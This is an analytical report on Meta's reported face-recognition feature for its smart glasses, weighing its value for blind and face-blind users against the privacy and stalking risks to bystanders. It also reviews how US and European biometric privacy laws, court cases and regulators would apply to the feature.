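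Some of the people and groups who speak for blind users also work with Meta. Be My Eyes does, and the American Council of the Blind is one of several organizations helping Meta donate glasses to blind veterans, according to a press release from Lighthouse Guild, which is also taking part. Their support for the company may well be sincere, since free glasses that read a menu aloud are useful to blind people.

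Blind wearers already benefit from the glasses without face recognition, and adding it would help them further. Donald Overton, a US Army veteran who lost his sight in a blast in Iraq, uses the glasses to get through airports and read menus, according to Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026).

### What happened when blind people tried it

Facebook tested a contacts-only version of this idea years ago. The 2018 paper had four authors, three of them affiliated with Facebook. After the interviews, they built Accessibility Bot, which ran in the Messenger app on a phone. The user pointed the camera, heard how many faces were in view and tapped twice to send the picture to a server. A few seconds later, the bot read out names from left to right. It named only people who were among the user's 200 closest Facebook friends and had turned on photo-tagging suggestions.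 It called everyone else an "unknown person", and the system discarded the picture afterwards.

Six legally blind people were paid $100 a day to use the bot in their daily lives for a week. Four found it helpful. The two with a little remaining sight rated it "very helpful", while the two who were totally blind generally found it no help at all, mainly because they couldn't aim the camera.

The software was right more than 97 percent of the time on a standard collection of photographs. Participants estimated that it was right 63 percent of the time on average in daily life, with individual estimates from 20 to 90 percent. These estimates were impressions, though participants often asked a sighted person to check the names. Their pictures were often dark or blurred, or showed only part of a face, and some friends no longer looked like their tagged photos.

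Glasses don't fully solve the problem of aiming the camera, although recognition software has improved a lot since 2018 and a wearer doesn't have to hold up a phone. *From the Lab to People's Home* (2022) found that smart glasses captured fewer of the interactions of people born blind than of people who lost their sight later. People born blind tended to turn an ear toward a sound. If they do this when a friend speaks, the camera may point away from the friend. A wider camera view would help, but it would also capture more bystanders.

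Meta would learn little from an average score for all wearers with poor sight. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, recommends reporting results separately for groups with different functional needs. An average for Accessibility Bot would have hidden that it worked worst for the people who could see least.

All six participants would have preferred continuous recognition to the double tap, which the researchers included so that users would scan faces only on purpose. One participant complained that the bot answered too late. The most useful design for a blind wearer could therefore be close to super sensing, which gives bystanders the most reason to worry.

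*Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021) describes blind participants who wore smart glasses that recognized members of the research lab. One looked forward to greeting relatives before they spoke, and another wanted to find a particular person in a group. A third would happily build a collection of friends' pictures "if my friends wanted to". This participant had been to a convention where rooms were full of blind people who didn't know who else was there, and suggested that attendees could share their pictures with each other. None of the participants had tried adding faces themselves, so they were describing what they hoped for, which was a gallery that includes only people who agree to it.

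### How far the argument from equality goes

All eight people Zhao and colleagues interviewed believed they had a right to know who was around them, because sighted people always know. This is probably the best argument for the feature. A sighted employee who walks into a meeting can see that her manager is there before she makes a joke about him, and it seems unfair to deny a blind colleague the same knowledge if a cheap device could provide it.

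The argument for giving blind wearers facial recognition is strongest for people they know. Sighted passengers on a bus don't know the names of the strangers opposite them, so equality doesn't require a gallery of everyone with a public Instagram account. One interviewee would also have liked to recognize the president of an organization at an event and introduce herself. A sighted guest could do that only after seeing a picture of the president, and an opt-in gallery for the event would give a blind guest the same chance.

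### Who else would benefit

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can see faces but have trouble recognizing them, in severe cases even those of close relatives. Some have it all their lives, and others acquire it through a brain injury or stroke. Estimates often put the lifelong form at around 2 percent of the population, though they depend on how strictly researchers define it. People with face blindness learn to rely on hair, clothes and voices, so they can fail to recognize a colleague who has a new haircut. A quiet spoken prompt from the glasses could spare them a lot of embarrassment.

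Bosworth also mentioned older people and veterans with brain injuries. Name Tag could help the many people who forget names, too. The benefit to each would be small, but a teacher who meets 150 new pupils every September might use the feature more often than a blind person with a small circle of friends.

| What the wearer wants | Faces needed in the gallery | Would personal enrollment be enough? |
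| --- | --- | --- |
| To know which friends are in the room (blindness) | Friends, relatives and colleagues | Yes |
| To recognize familiar people (face blindness) | The same | Yes |
| To recall who someone is and how they met (memory loss) | People the wearer has met | Yes, with notes about earlier meetings |
| To find their own child in a playground | The child | Yes |
| To recall the name of someone they met once | People the wearer has met | Only if the wearer saved the face at the time |
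| To find out who is at a convention | Attendees who share pictures | Yes, if attendees exchange pictures beforehand |
| To recognize a public figure they have never met | Public figures | No |

Nearly all of these uses need only faces that the wearer has enrolled. The exception is recognizing someone the wearer has met once, which works best if the app saves every face the wearer encounters. The code that Buchodi found could do this.

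### The April 2026 letter

On 13 April 2026, 75 organizations asked Zuckerberg to halt the plan and publicly disavow it, in a letter published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). The signatories included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the digital rights group Fight for the Future, two state coalitions against domestic violence, and the Massachusetts branch of the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. The letter is part of a campaign called "Eyewear, Not Spyware!", according to EPIC (2026).

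The groups asked Meta never to release face recognition on any wearable device. They wanted it to disclose the cases it knows of in which people used its wearables for stalking, harassment, or domestic or sexual violence, and how it responded. They also wanted to know about any past or planned discussions of the devices with law enforcement, particularly Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). They asked Meta to stop opposing laws that would require explicit consent for biometric data, and to consult affected communities before deciding to add biometric identification to consumer devices, although agreeing never to release face recognition would leave little to consult about.

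The groups wrote that design changes, opt-outs and gradual safeguards could not resolve their concerns, because the technology itself is dangerous. Their letter did not discuss blind people or accessibility, which is a real gap because they asked Meta to give up every version of the feature, including one that recognizes only friends who have agreed to it.

Two weeks earlier, 64 groups had signed the Consumer Federation of America's *Meta Rayban Letter* (2026), which also warned of scammers, blackmailers and risks to national security. Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties* reported that senators and EPIC had sent their own letters.

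### How a name could lead to harm

Most of the dangers in the April letter begin when a wearer learns a stranger's name. A man who notices a woman on the subway and gets her name from the glasses could look her up on one of the American websites that sell people's addresses and phone numbers. If her name is common, he can narrow the results by city and approximate age, both of which he already knows. If the glasses also give him her Instagram account, her posts may show which gym she goes to and when.

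The table compares what the groups predict with the evidence they cite.

| Who could be harmed | How, according to the groups | Evidence they cite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and girls, abuse victims | Stalkers and abusers identify, locate and track them | People have covertly filmed women with Meta glasses and posted the videos |
| Immigrants | Agents use the glasses to pick out people for enforcement | A CBP agent wore Meta glasses on an immigration raid in Los Angeles |
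| Protesters and government critics | Agents identify them, which discourages others from speaking | No case involving glasses |
| LGBTQ+ people | Someone identifies and outs them | Hate incidents in 2024 that led to at least 84 injuries and 10 deaths, with no stated link to glasses |
| Visitors to abortion and IVF clinics | Opponents wait outside and identify them | No case |
| Workers and executives in controversial industries | Opponents identify and harass them | No case |
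| Black and East Asian people | The software mistakes them for someone else | Higher error rates, and false arrests after police searches |

The groups said that these are not "hypothetical harms". The covert filming, the raid and the false arrests did happen, but Meta hasn't released Name Tag, so the harms from it are still predictions. Some are well founded, because people already use the glasses to film women without consent, and at least a few of those people would probably want to know the women's names.

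Other predictions depend heavily on whose faces are in the gallery. The letter's warning that any wearer could profile "every person they encounter" would be true of a universal lookup tool, but two of the Times's sources said that Meta wasn't planning one. An immigration agent would learn very little from a gallery of his own Facebook friends. ICE also already has face recognition. The Times reported that Democratic lawmakers had asked it to stop using the technology on American streets. Agents might still prefer consumer glasses because they look ordinary and may leave fewer official records.

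### The argument from practical anonymity

Hundreds of people may see a commuter's face on her way to work, but almost none of them would know who she is. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU called this "practical anonymity" in the Times article. It exists because identifying a stranger takes effort, not because any rule guarantees it. Someone could follow her home or show her picture around the neighborhood, but this might take hours, and few people would bother. Face recognition could cut that time to seconds, so many more people might identify strangers, and for worse reasons.

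People rely on anonymity among strangers when they visit a clinic, attend an addiction support group or join a demonstration. They accept being seen because strangers can't connect what they see to the rest of a person's life. Some of the harm could occur even if nobody looked up a name, since a nurse who thinks someone might identify her at a protest may stay home.

Being identified by a stranger's glasses is different from being recognized by a neighbor, even in a small village where almost everyone would know the woman outside the clinic. Villagers know each other, while a wearer could learn her name without her learning anything about him. She could also avoid her neighbors by going to a clinic in another town, but that wouldn't protect her from glasses that could search a gallery of several hundred million people. These differences are a reply to the obvious objection that nobody has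 ever had a right to go unrecognized in public.

A version that recognized only the wearer's contacts would preserve most people's anonymity among strangers, but it would still weaken their anonymity in crowds. A manager who walked past a demonstration wearing the glasses could learn which of his employees were there, including some he would not otherwise have noticed.

### The argument that people would get used to it

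In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026), who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls accessibility a "Trojan horse" for face recognition. The article compares Meta's approach to a Super Bowl advertisement in which the camera company Ring promised to find lost puppies. The worry is that Meta would start with a use that few people could oppose. As the glasses spread, bystanders would get used to strangers who might know their names, and Meta could then add more people to the gallery of faces the glasses can recognize without much resistance.

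A nearly blind participant in the 2018 study argued that airports already scan people's faces, so he should be allowed to benefit from the technology too. That is a reasonable argument for him to make, but it also shows how one use of face recognition can become a reason to accept the next.

Facebook's own history is evidence against the argument that widespread use makes face recognition permanent. The company shut down its system even though many users had opted in. Expensive lawsuits may have contributed to that decision.

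Representative polls repeated over several years could show whether people are getting used to face recognition in glasses, but there don't seem to be any about Name Tag. Wang and colleagues ran their survey only once, so it can't show a change in attitudes.

Supporters might also welcome the glasses becoming common, because disabled users would stand out less if millions of people wore similar ones. One participant in the 2018 study worried that pointing a phone around a room would make him "look like a creep" and draw attention to his disability.

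### When the abuser is already a contact

A contacts-only gallery would stop a stalker from identifying a woman he has never met, but it would offer less protection to a woman whose abuser is her former husband. He already knows her name and face, so he would learn nothing new from the glasses when he looked straight at her.

The glasses could pick her out when he would have missed her. A man in a railway station at rush hour can't study everyone who passes, but software could check each face and alert him to hers. It might recognize her even if she had changed her hair. With super sensing, he wouldn't have to be looking for her, and the glasses might keep a record of where and when he had passed her.

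Supporters can reply that abusers have better tools. A tracking tag hidden in a victim's car works from miles away, while the glasses work only if the abuser is close enough to get a usable picture of her. This argument is convincing for a feature that identifies one person on request, but less convincing for continual scanning, which wouldn't require access to her car or phone and would leave her no device to find and remove.

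She would also need a way out of his gallery. If Meta built the gallery from Facebook friends, she could block him, and Meta could delete her faceprint from his phone. If he had enrolled her himself, blocking him might change nothing, and she might not know she was in the gallery. A personal gallery is the least intrusive option for strangers, but it could be harder for her to leave than one based on Facebook friends. Meta could let people refuse enrollment, but it would probably have to keep a faceprint of her to recognize her when he tried to add her again.

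Disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and partner violence, according to Aboulafia. So although blind people could be among those who gain most from Name Tag, they could also be among those most at risk from it.

### Whether Meta could limit it to people who need it

Meta already has ways to reach people with sight loss. In August 2026 it announced that it would give 15,000 pairs of Ray-Ban glasses to an Irish charity (Moon, 2026, *Meta is giving away 15,000 AI glasses to blind and visually impaired*). With partners like this, Meta could turn Name Tag on only for accounts whose users had their sight loss confirmed by a charity or doctor, so a stalker couldn't get it just by buying the glasses. The donation equals about 0.2 percent of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025. At that scale, bystanders would rarely meet someone with the feature.

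The US national library service for blind and print-disabled readers already has a check like this, requiring a professional to certify each applicant. But many people with face blindness have no diagnosis, and somebody would have to keep a list of who is disabled. Phone companies let anyone turn on a screen reader without proof, and many disabled people would rather have face recognition on the same terms. Some people would also cheat, and some who qualify could still use the feature abusively. Even so, far fewer people would have the feature than if every wearer could use it.

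Meta could restrict the software and still sell everyone the same frames, so blind wearers wouldn't have to give up the glasses' ordinary look.

A restricted version is therefore technically possible, but Meta doesn't seem to want one. Zuckerberg reportedly sees face recognition as a way to set the glasses apart from competitors' products, and a feature for a fraction of a percent of customers would hardly do that. In 2025, Meta planned to introduce the feature at a conference for blind people and then release it to the general public. Aboulafia quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence".

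Aboulafia also argues that Meta's proposed feature is much broader than the face recognition tools blind people use today. This is true of recognizing people with public accounts, but less clearly true of recognizing contacts, because Seeing AI and OrCam also announce people's names. The main difference would be that Meta could supply the faces from its own platforms.

### Whether stopping Meta would change much

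If Meta abandoned Name Tag, people could still photograph a stranger and upload the picture to PimEyes, and the Harvard students identified people through Meta's glasses without Meta's help. A competitor could also sell the same feature. On this view, a promise from Meta to drop Name Tag would deprive blind people of a convenient tool but do little to stop a determined stalker.

Opponents can answer that most people who misuse technology aren't that determined. The students had to connect several services and write software, while a wearer with Name Tag would only have to ask a question. Even a low rate of misuse could involve many people. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 belonged to someone who would misuse the feature, that would be 7,000 people, few of whom would have built such a system themselves. Ease also matters because some harassment is impulsive.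 A man might ask his glasses for the name of a woman who has just turned him down in a bar, but he might not go home and search for it.

Public pressure seems to have some effect on Meta. Quintin and Alajaji credited public outcry for the removal of the face recognition code in June. But Meta could put the code back in any update, so this is evidence only that pressure can delay the feature.

The effect of a promise from Meta would also depend on which version of the feature it gave up. A contacts-only version that works on request would add little to what an abuser can already do, and blind people would lose a useful tool if Meta dropped it. A version that recognized people from public Instagram accounts would add more, because it could identify people whom PimEyes can't. In the long run, the groups' demand that Meta stop fighting consent laws may matter more than their demand that it drop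 Name Tag, since a law could also bind Meta's competitors.

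## Which laws apply, and what they would require

The United States has no federal law specifically about face recognition in consumer devices. Name Tag would instead come under a few state laws, a federal order that binds only Meta and, abroad, European data protection law. Meta knows most of these rules well because it has already paid billions of dollars in cases involving an earlier system for identifying people by their faces.

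### Facebook's photo-tagging system

In 2010, Facebook launched Tag Suggestions, which named friends in uploaded photos. Judge Nelson's 2024 opinion in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* describes how it worked. The software computed a faceprint, which Facebook called a face signature, for each face and compared it only with templates of the uploader's connections who had face recognition turned on. Facebook made templates only for its own users, and it deleted each signature immediately, whether or not the software found a match.

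Tag Suggestions was very close to a contacts-only version of Name Tag. The glasses would use a live camera instead of uploaded photos, and the code that Buchodi tested kept the faceprints of people it couldn't match, which Tag Suggestions did not do.

Users in Illinois sued Facebook because it had not asked for their consent first, and Texas later sued on behalf of its residents for the same reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a broader privacy case.

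| Who brought the case | Year of settlement | Amount | What it concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The FTC | 2019 | $5 billion | Misleading users about their control over personal information |
| Facebook users in Illinois | 2020 | $650 million | Collecting biometric data through photo tagging |
| The state of Texas | 2024 | $1.4 billion | Using biometric data without consent |

The FTC (2019) imposed its $5 billion penalty mainly because Facebook had violated a 2012 privacy order. Face recognition was a small part of that case, so the penalty is a poor guide to what Name Tag could cost Meta. The two state settlements, which total $2.05 billion, are a better guide. Facebook had offered the $650 million settlement in July 2020. When an Instagram user sued the next month, a spokesperson said that Instagram "doesn't use face recognition technology", according to Fortune (2020).

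Texas sued Meta in February 2022, after the company had closed its earlier facial recognition system in November 2021 and promised to delete the faceprints. The state attorney general's office said the resulting settlement was the largest ever obtained by a single state (George and Newman, 2024). If Meta released Name Tag and then withdrew it after complaints, it could still have to pay for the faceprints it had already made.

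### What the FTC order demands

The 2019 settlement also led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which bars Meta from creating a face recognition template for certain users until it has clearly explained how it will use the template and obtained their "affirmative express consent". The explanation has to be separate from Meta's privacy policy and terms.

This rule protects people who had the "Tag Suggestions" setting when the order took effect or who received it afterwards. Meta closed the system in 2021, so someone who first joined Instagram in 2024 probably never had the setting. Gizmodo's *Concerns Over Meta’s Smart Glasses Have Reached the U.S. Senate* says Meta agreed to get users' consent before scanning their faces, which is a broader commitment than the one in the order's text.

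Another provision applies when a user has already agreed to one use of their faceprint. For example, if someone had let Meta use their faceprint to recover a hacked account, Meta would need new consent before the glasses could use the faceprint. This provision is hard to apply to users whom Meta never asked for consent. The FTC later proposed extending the main rule to any user whose biometric information Meta had collected for another purpose, which suggests the agency saw the same gap.

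The order gives people who don't use Meta's products no right to consent. It defines a user as an identified person from whom Meta has obtained information to give them access to its products, and a template as data for predicting whether a particular user's face appears in a picture. A woman with no Meta account is not a user, so her faceprint is not a template, even if the glasses compute it repeatedly.

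Other parts of the order do cover her, because they apply to information about any consumer, including photos and biometric data. They prohibit Meta from misrepresenting how it collects or uses that information. If Meta promised that the glasses discarded strangers' faceprints while the app kept them, the FTC could treat this as a violation. But this prohibition wouldn't stop Meta from keeping the faceprints if it openly said so.

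Meta also has to review the privacy risks of every new product before release. For a product that uses biometric data, it must write a report that describes:

- what information it will collect, and how it will use, keep and share it
- how it will notify users and get their consent, if it does
- the risks, and the safeguards against them
- any other safeguards it knows of but did not adopt, and why

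The last item could matter a great deal for Name Tag. If Meta had considered limiting the gallery to people who opt in, for example, and had not done so, it would have to explain why in writing. A summary goes to Zuckerberg and an outside assessor every quarter, and the FTC can ask for a copy, but the public doesn't get one.

The order doesn't require the FTC to approve a launch. Meta does the review itself, and only has to consider whether *users* receive enough notice. It has also reportedly loosened its internal review process. The assessor checks the privacy program every two years until 2040, so Meta could add a harmful feature to millions of glasses before anyone outside the company examined the decision. The order still constrains Meta because the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, though a bystander can't sue Meta for breaking it.

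### Illinois and the right to sue

Bystanders have more power in Illinois. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company may not "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" a scan of someone's face geometry without their written permission. It must first tell them in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. A company that possesses such data must also publish a schedule for destroying it within three years of the person's last interaction with the company.

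People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for their actual losses if these are higher. Under a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's data in the same way owes that person only one award. Even so, if Meta made faceprints of a million Illinois residents without permission, it could owe between $1 billion and $5 billion.

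The law also protects people who have never used the company's products. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but friends had uploaded pictures of him, and Facebook's software had computed face signatures from them. A trial judge thought it would be unreasonable to make Facebook get consent from strangers. The appeals court disagreed, because the law refers to "a person's or a customer's" data and so covers people who aren't customers.

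Zellmer still lost, because the court held that the law covers only data that can identify someone and that, on the evidence in the case, a face signature couldn't identify anyone. Facebook had no template of Zellmer to compare it with, and the signature existed for a fraction of a second.

This would help Meta if Name Tag immediately deleted the faceprint of everyone it failed to match. It would help much less with the strangers' faceprints in the NameTagsPending folder. Meta would find it hard to argue that these can't identify anyone, because the app or the wearer could still put names to them later.

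### Whether storage on the phone changes the answer

Meta's better defense would be that the faceprints belong to the wearer. In *Barnett v. Apple Inc.* (2022), Justice Oden Johnson of the Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument about Face ID and Apple's fingerprint reader. Three users claimed that Apple possessed and had collected their biometric data because it owned and updated the software. The court replied that they were confusing the product with the company, because the device and software were tools and "it is the user herself who utilizes these tools" to record her own face. The features were optional, the data stayed on her device, and she could delete it at any time.

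On 7 August 2026, in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (published on FindLaw), a federal appeals court applied the reasoning in *Barnett* to other people's faces. *Barnett* alone wouldn't settle much about Name Tag, because the users in that case had scanned themselves. Samsung's photo app automatically made a faceprint of every face in a user's pictures and grouped the pictures by person. The users who sued said they couldn't turn this off. The court still ruled for Samsung, because the users had not plausibly alleged that the company controlled the data.

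To explain what it meant by control, the court imagined a company that sells a camera lucida, a prism that helps artists trace what they see. An artist might use it to fill a portfolio with accurate portraits, but the company wouldn't possess the faces in them. The court applied the same reasoning to pictures of friends, family and "other passersby", as long as the faceprints "remain parked within the confines of the user's own personal device".

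The table compares both cases with two possible versions of Name Tag.

| | Apple's Face ID | Samsung's photo app | Gallery the wearer makes | Gallery Meta supplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose faceprints? | The user's own | Anyone in the user's photos | Anyone the wearer adds | People Meta selects |
| Who decides to make them? | The user | The app makes them automatically | The wearer | Meta |
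| Where are they? | On the device | On the device, as far as the users could show | On the phone, perhaps with copies for syncing | On the phone, and at least briefly with Meta if it computes them |
| Does the company control them? | No | The users did not show that it did | Probably not, if Meta can't access them | Very likely |

The Illinois law therefore probably doesn't apply to Meta if the wearer builds the gallery on the phone. Meta would be in a much weaker position if it computed faceprints from Facebook profile photos on its servers and sent them to the wearer. It would have obtained the data before the phone did, so deleting its own copies wouldn't help. Neither the wearer nor the person in the photo would have used a tool to capture anything. *Barnett* depended on users having enrolled themselves and being able to delete their data, but a friend whose faceprint is on somebody else's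 phone hasn't enrolled and can't delete it.

Meta could make a lawsuit harder to win by sending profile photos to the phone and having the phone compute the faceprints. It would then argue, as Samsung did, that it only supplied the software. The Samsung users lost partly because they did not claim that the company could access, modify or use the faceprints. People suing Meta could answer that it chose the faces and could change the gallery remotely. They would have a stronger argument than the Samsung users, because the gallery that Buchodi found appeared designed for Meta to fill that way.

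The two federal decisions could leave strangers in the NameTagsPending folder unprotected. Unlike Zellmer's, their faceprints last long enough to identify them, but Meta may not control the faceprints if they never leave the phone. The Illinois Supreme Court, which has the final word on Illinois statutes, could still close this gap by deciding that a company that designs software to save strangers' faces is responsible for more than a maker of prisms.

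### Texas

Illinois, Texas and Washington are the three states with separate biometric privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026). Several other states give biometric data special protection within broader privacy laws.

In Texas, a company can't capture a record of someone's face geometry for a commercial purpose unless it informs them first and they consent, though the consent doesn't have to be in writing. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, five times the highest fixed award in Illinois, but only the state attorney general can sue.

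Under an amendment to Texas's biometric law that took effect in January 2026, a company can't treat a picture's presence on the internet as consent unless the person in the picture made it public. If Meta built a gallery of people with public Instagram accounts, it might therefore argue that a Texan who posts selfies on such an account has agreed to a faceprint. The amendment doesn't clearly go that far, since it mainly describes when a picture is not enough to show consent, and the argument would fail for pictures that somebody else had posted. The amendment also exempts much AI training from the law, but not systems that people use to identify particular individuals.

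It is less clear whether storage on the phone would protect Meta in Texas. The state's large cases against Meta and Google were settled without rulings like *Barnett*. A Texas court would have to decide whether Meta or the wearer had captured the face, because Meta clearly has a commercial purpose when it sells the glasses, while a wearer who saves a cousin's face probably does not.

Texas is already investigating the glasses. Attorney General Ken Paxton announced on 20 May 2026 that his office had sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for information, according to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*. He wants to know whether the glasses record people unlawfully or collect biometric data without adequate notice or consent. His office said the recording light is off in what it called an "always enabled" mode,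 in which the glasses process video for Meta's AI, and cited reports that Meta's face blurring doesn't always work.

Paxton's action is an investigation, not a lawsuit, and he announced it two weeks before the reports about the companion app's code. His office is examining whether Meta has misled consumers about how it uses their data, according to the National Law Review. Texas could pursue that claim even if Meta never released Name Tag. The models that Buchodi found were in an app that anyone in Texas could download, so the state also has reason to ask about them.

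### Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats a faceprint as biometric data if it can single out a person. Article 9 prohibits using such data to identify people unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which for Name Tag would have to come from the person in front of the camera.

Meta might also rely on the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", such as a picture on an open Instagram account. European data protection authorities rejected this reasoning in guidance on police face recognition, saying that someone who publishes a photograph has not also published the biometric data that software can extract from it. Their approach is stricter than the Texas amendment.

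The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". A wearer who keeps a gallery of relatives to use at family dinners would probably qualify. The exemption is much less likely to apply on the street. In 2014, the EU's highest court ruled that it didn't cover a security camera that František Ryneš, a Czech man, had put on his house after attackers broke his windows, because the camera also filmed the public footpath. Glasses that check every face on a footpath seem harder to defend than a fixed camera that protects a home, although the court has not ruled on glasses.

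The household exemption wouldn't protect Meta in any case. According to the GDPR's introduction, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, if they are controllers or processors. A controller decides why and how to process the data. Meta would fit this description if it supplied the gallery, but if the gallery were on the wearer's phone, Meta would probably argue that the wearer is the controller.

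European law may be tougher than Illinois law on this point. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited, the EU court held that the community was jointly responsible with its members because it had organized and encouraged the preaching. The community did not need to have access to the notes to be responsible. A regulator could use similar reasoning against a company that designs an app to remember strangers' faces, even if the company never receives the face data. In Illinois, by contrast, the recent decisions depend on whether the company controls the data.

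A GDPR fine can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta would be about $8 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Facebook has also yielded to a European regulator before. It turned off Tag Suggestions in Europe in 2012 after a review by the Irish data protection authority, and it did not offer face recognition there again until 2018, when it asked users for their consent.

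Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also imposed a narrower ban on AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Meta would violate this ban if it filled a gallery by collecting faces from all over the web, as PimEyes does. It is less clear whether the ban would cover Meta's use of its own photo collection. Users uploaded those pictures to Meta's servers, so Meta could argue that it had not scraped anything. A regulator might answer that the resulting database was just as indiscriminate, but the ban refers to how a company gets the pictures as well as what it builds with them.

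The Act's better-known ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement. The Act also largely exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so for Name Tag it would again mainly affect Meta rather than the wearer. A system that identifies people at a distance without their involvement can count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and accuracy testing, though the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay those duties.

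Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, may go further. In October 2025, its data protection authority asked for a national ban on remote biometric identification, according to Biometric Update's *Norway’s data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification*. On 25 August 2026, Digitalisation Minister Karianne Tung said the government wanted to regulate smart glasses and was considering measures that could include banning face recognition of people in public, according to Le360's *Smart glasses could face tighter rules over privacy concerns* (2026). CTV News reported that Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council asked shops to stop selling smart glasses until the law was clear.

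In June 2026, the data protection authorities of the G7 countries, which include Britain, compiled an overview of how each country was handling smart glasses (G7 data protection authorities, 2026).

### Letters to regulators and to Meta

The privacy group EPIC wrote to the FTC on 13 February, the day the Times published its report. It argued that releasing the feature would be an unfair and deceptive practice, would raise doubts about Meta's compliance with the federal children's privacy law, and would appear to violate the 2020 order (EPIC, 2026).

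The claim about the order is the weakest of these. EPIC said that Meta couldn't avoid breaking the order's ban on misrepresenting privacy protections, but a company can release an intrusive product without lying about it. The unfairness claim is more promising. The FTC would have to show that the practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Bystanders can hardly avoid glasses they don't notice. Meta would point to the benefits for blind people, which would carry more weight for a gallery of friends than for a gallery of strangers. In its case against Rite Aid, the FTC treated careless face recognition as unfair.

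EPIC also argued that even if each wearer could recognize only a few people, Meta itself might be able to track many more. This would depend on whether faceprints or matches ever reached Meta's servers.

The group sent similar letters to the nine states that, according to EPIC (2026), make up a consortium of state privacy regulators: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Oregon. None of the nine is among the three states with separate biometric laws, and the Texas investigation came from outside the consortium.

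Senators Markey, Wyden and Jeff Merkley wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 March to ask how Meta would get express consent from every person whose biometric data the glasses captured, including people who don't use its products (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The FTC order leaves this question open. The senators also asked whether wearers could upload pictures of people they know, whether bystanders could have their data deleted, and whether Meta would share results with the Department of Homeland Security (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026).

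The senators acknowledged that face recognition could help blind people, which the coalition letter in April did not. They asked whether Meta would match faces against Facebook and Instagram data and how long it would keep them, as Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses* reported. They set a deadline of 6 April, but no reply from Meta appears to be public. Specific answers would have settled much of the uncertainty about the gallery. Individual senators can't force a company to answer without a committee subpoena, and all three senators are Democrats, while Republicans controlled the committees.

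### The lawsuits of 2026

In September, two fathers and their children filed a proposed class action in federal court in Illinois. They claim that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos, including photos of people without accounts, to train and test Name Tag without consent, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). The complaint also covers Meta's image generators, Emu and Muse Image. The families are suing under the Illinois biometric law and California privacy and publicity laws, seeking damages and an order to stop the practice.

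The case doesn't depend on whether Meta releases the feature. If Meta extracted faceprints from Illinois residents' photos on its own computers, it couldn't easily use the defense that worked for Apple and Samsung. Where the plaintiffs say the faceprints are may therefore matter. Sumsub describes a comparison with faceprints on the wearer's phone, while the lawyers' statement in the Orange Leader refers to biometric information "stored by Meta".

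The public evidence for the claim is thin, since Buchodi's analysis doesn't show whose photographs Meta used. The families would probably need Meta's internal records to prove their claim, and they would get them only if the judge let the case proceed.

Other lawsuits concern what the glasses record. Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and the American branch of Luxottica in California on 4 March, claiming that the companies advertised privacy without clearly disclosing what happens to the footage, according to Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm. An amended class action of 31 August added claims for bystanders. The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that it alleges video from the glasses reached Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. If a court lets the bystanders' claims continue, the case could help establish what Meta owes people who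 never accepted its terms, although recording someone raises different legal questions from computing their faceprint.

### When a bystander has no one to sue

The law protects people least when the gallery stays on the wearer's phone. Suppose a woman with no Meta account learns that her former husband has added her face to his gallery. The FTC order gives her no right to refuse. In Illinois, she would probably lose a case against Meta, because he made the faceprint and controls it. She might be able to sue him instead, since the state's law defines "private entity" to include individuals, but most cases so far have been against companies. In Texas, she could only complain to the attorney general, who would have to show that somebody had captured her face for a commercial purpose.

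In many other states, she would have to rely on general laws. A stalking charge usually requires a pattern of behavior, and courts rarely treat looking at someone in a public place as an invasion of privacy. In Lyon, she could ask him to erase the faceprint and complain to the French data protection authority if he refused. He might argue that his gallery was a household matter, but that would be hard to defend if he used it to look for her in the street.

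She at least knows who he is. A stranger whose face ends up in a NameTagsPending folder wouldn't know that the glasses had measured it, who was wearing them or whose phone held the measurements. Even a generous right to sue would be of little use to the stranger without knowing whom to sue. One critic's comment to Fortune (2026), that privacy laws protect the people wearing the glasses and not the people they film, fairly describes the stranger's position in most of the United States. It is too broad for Europe, and for Illinois when the company holds the data.

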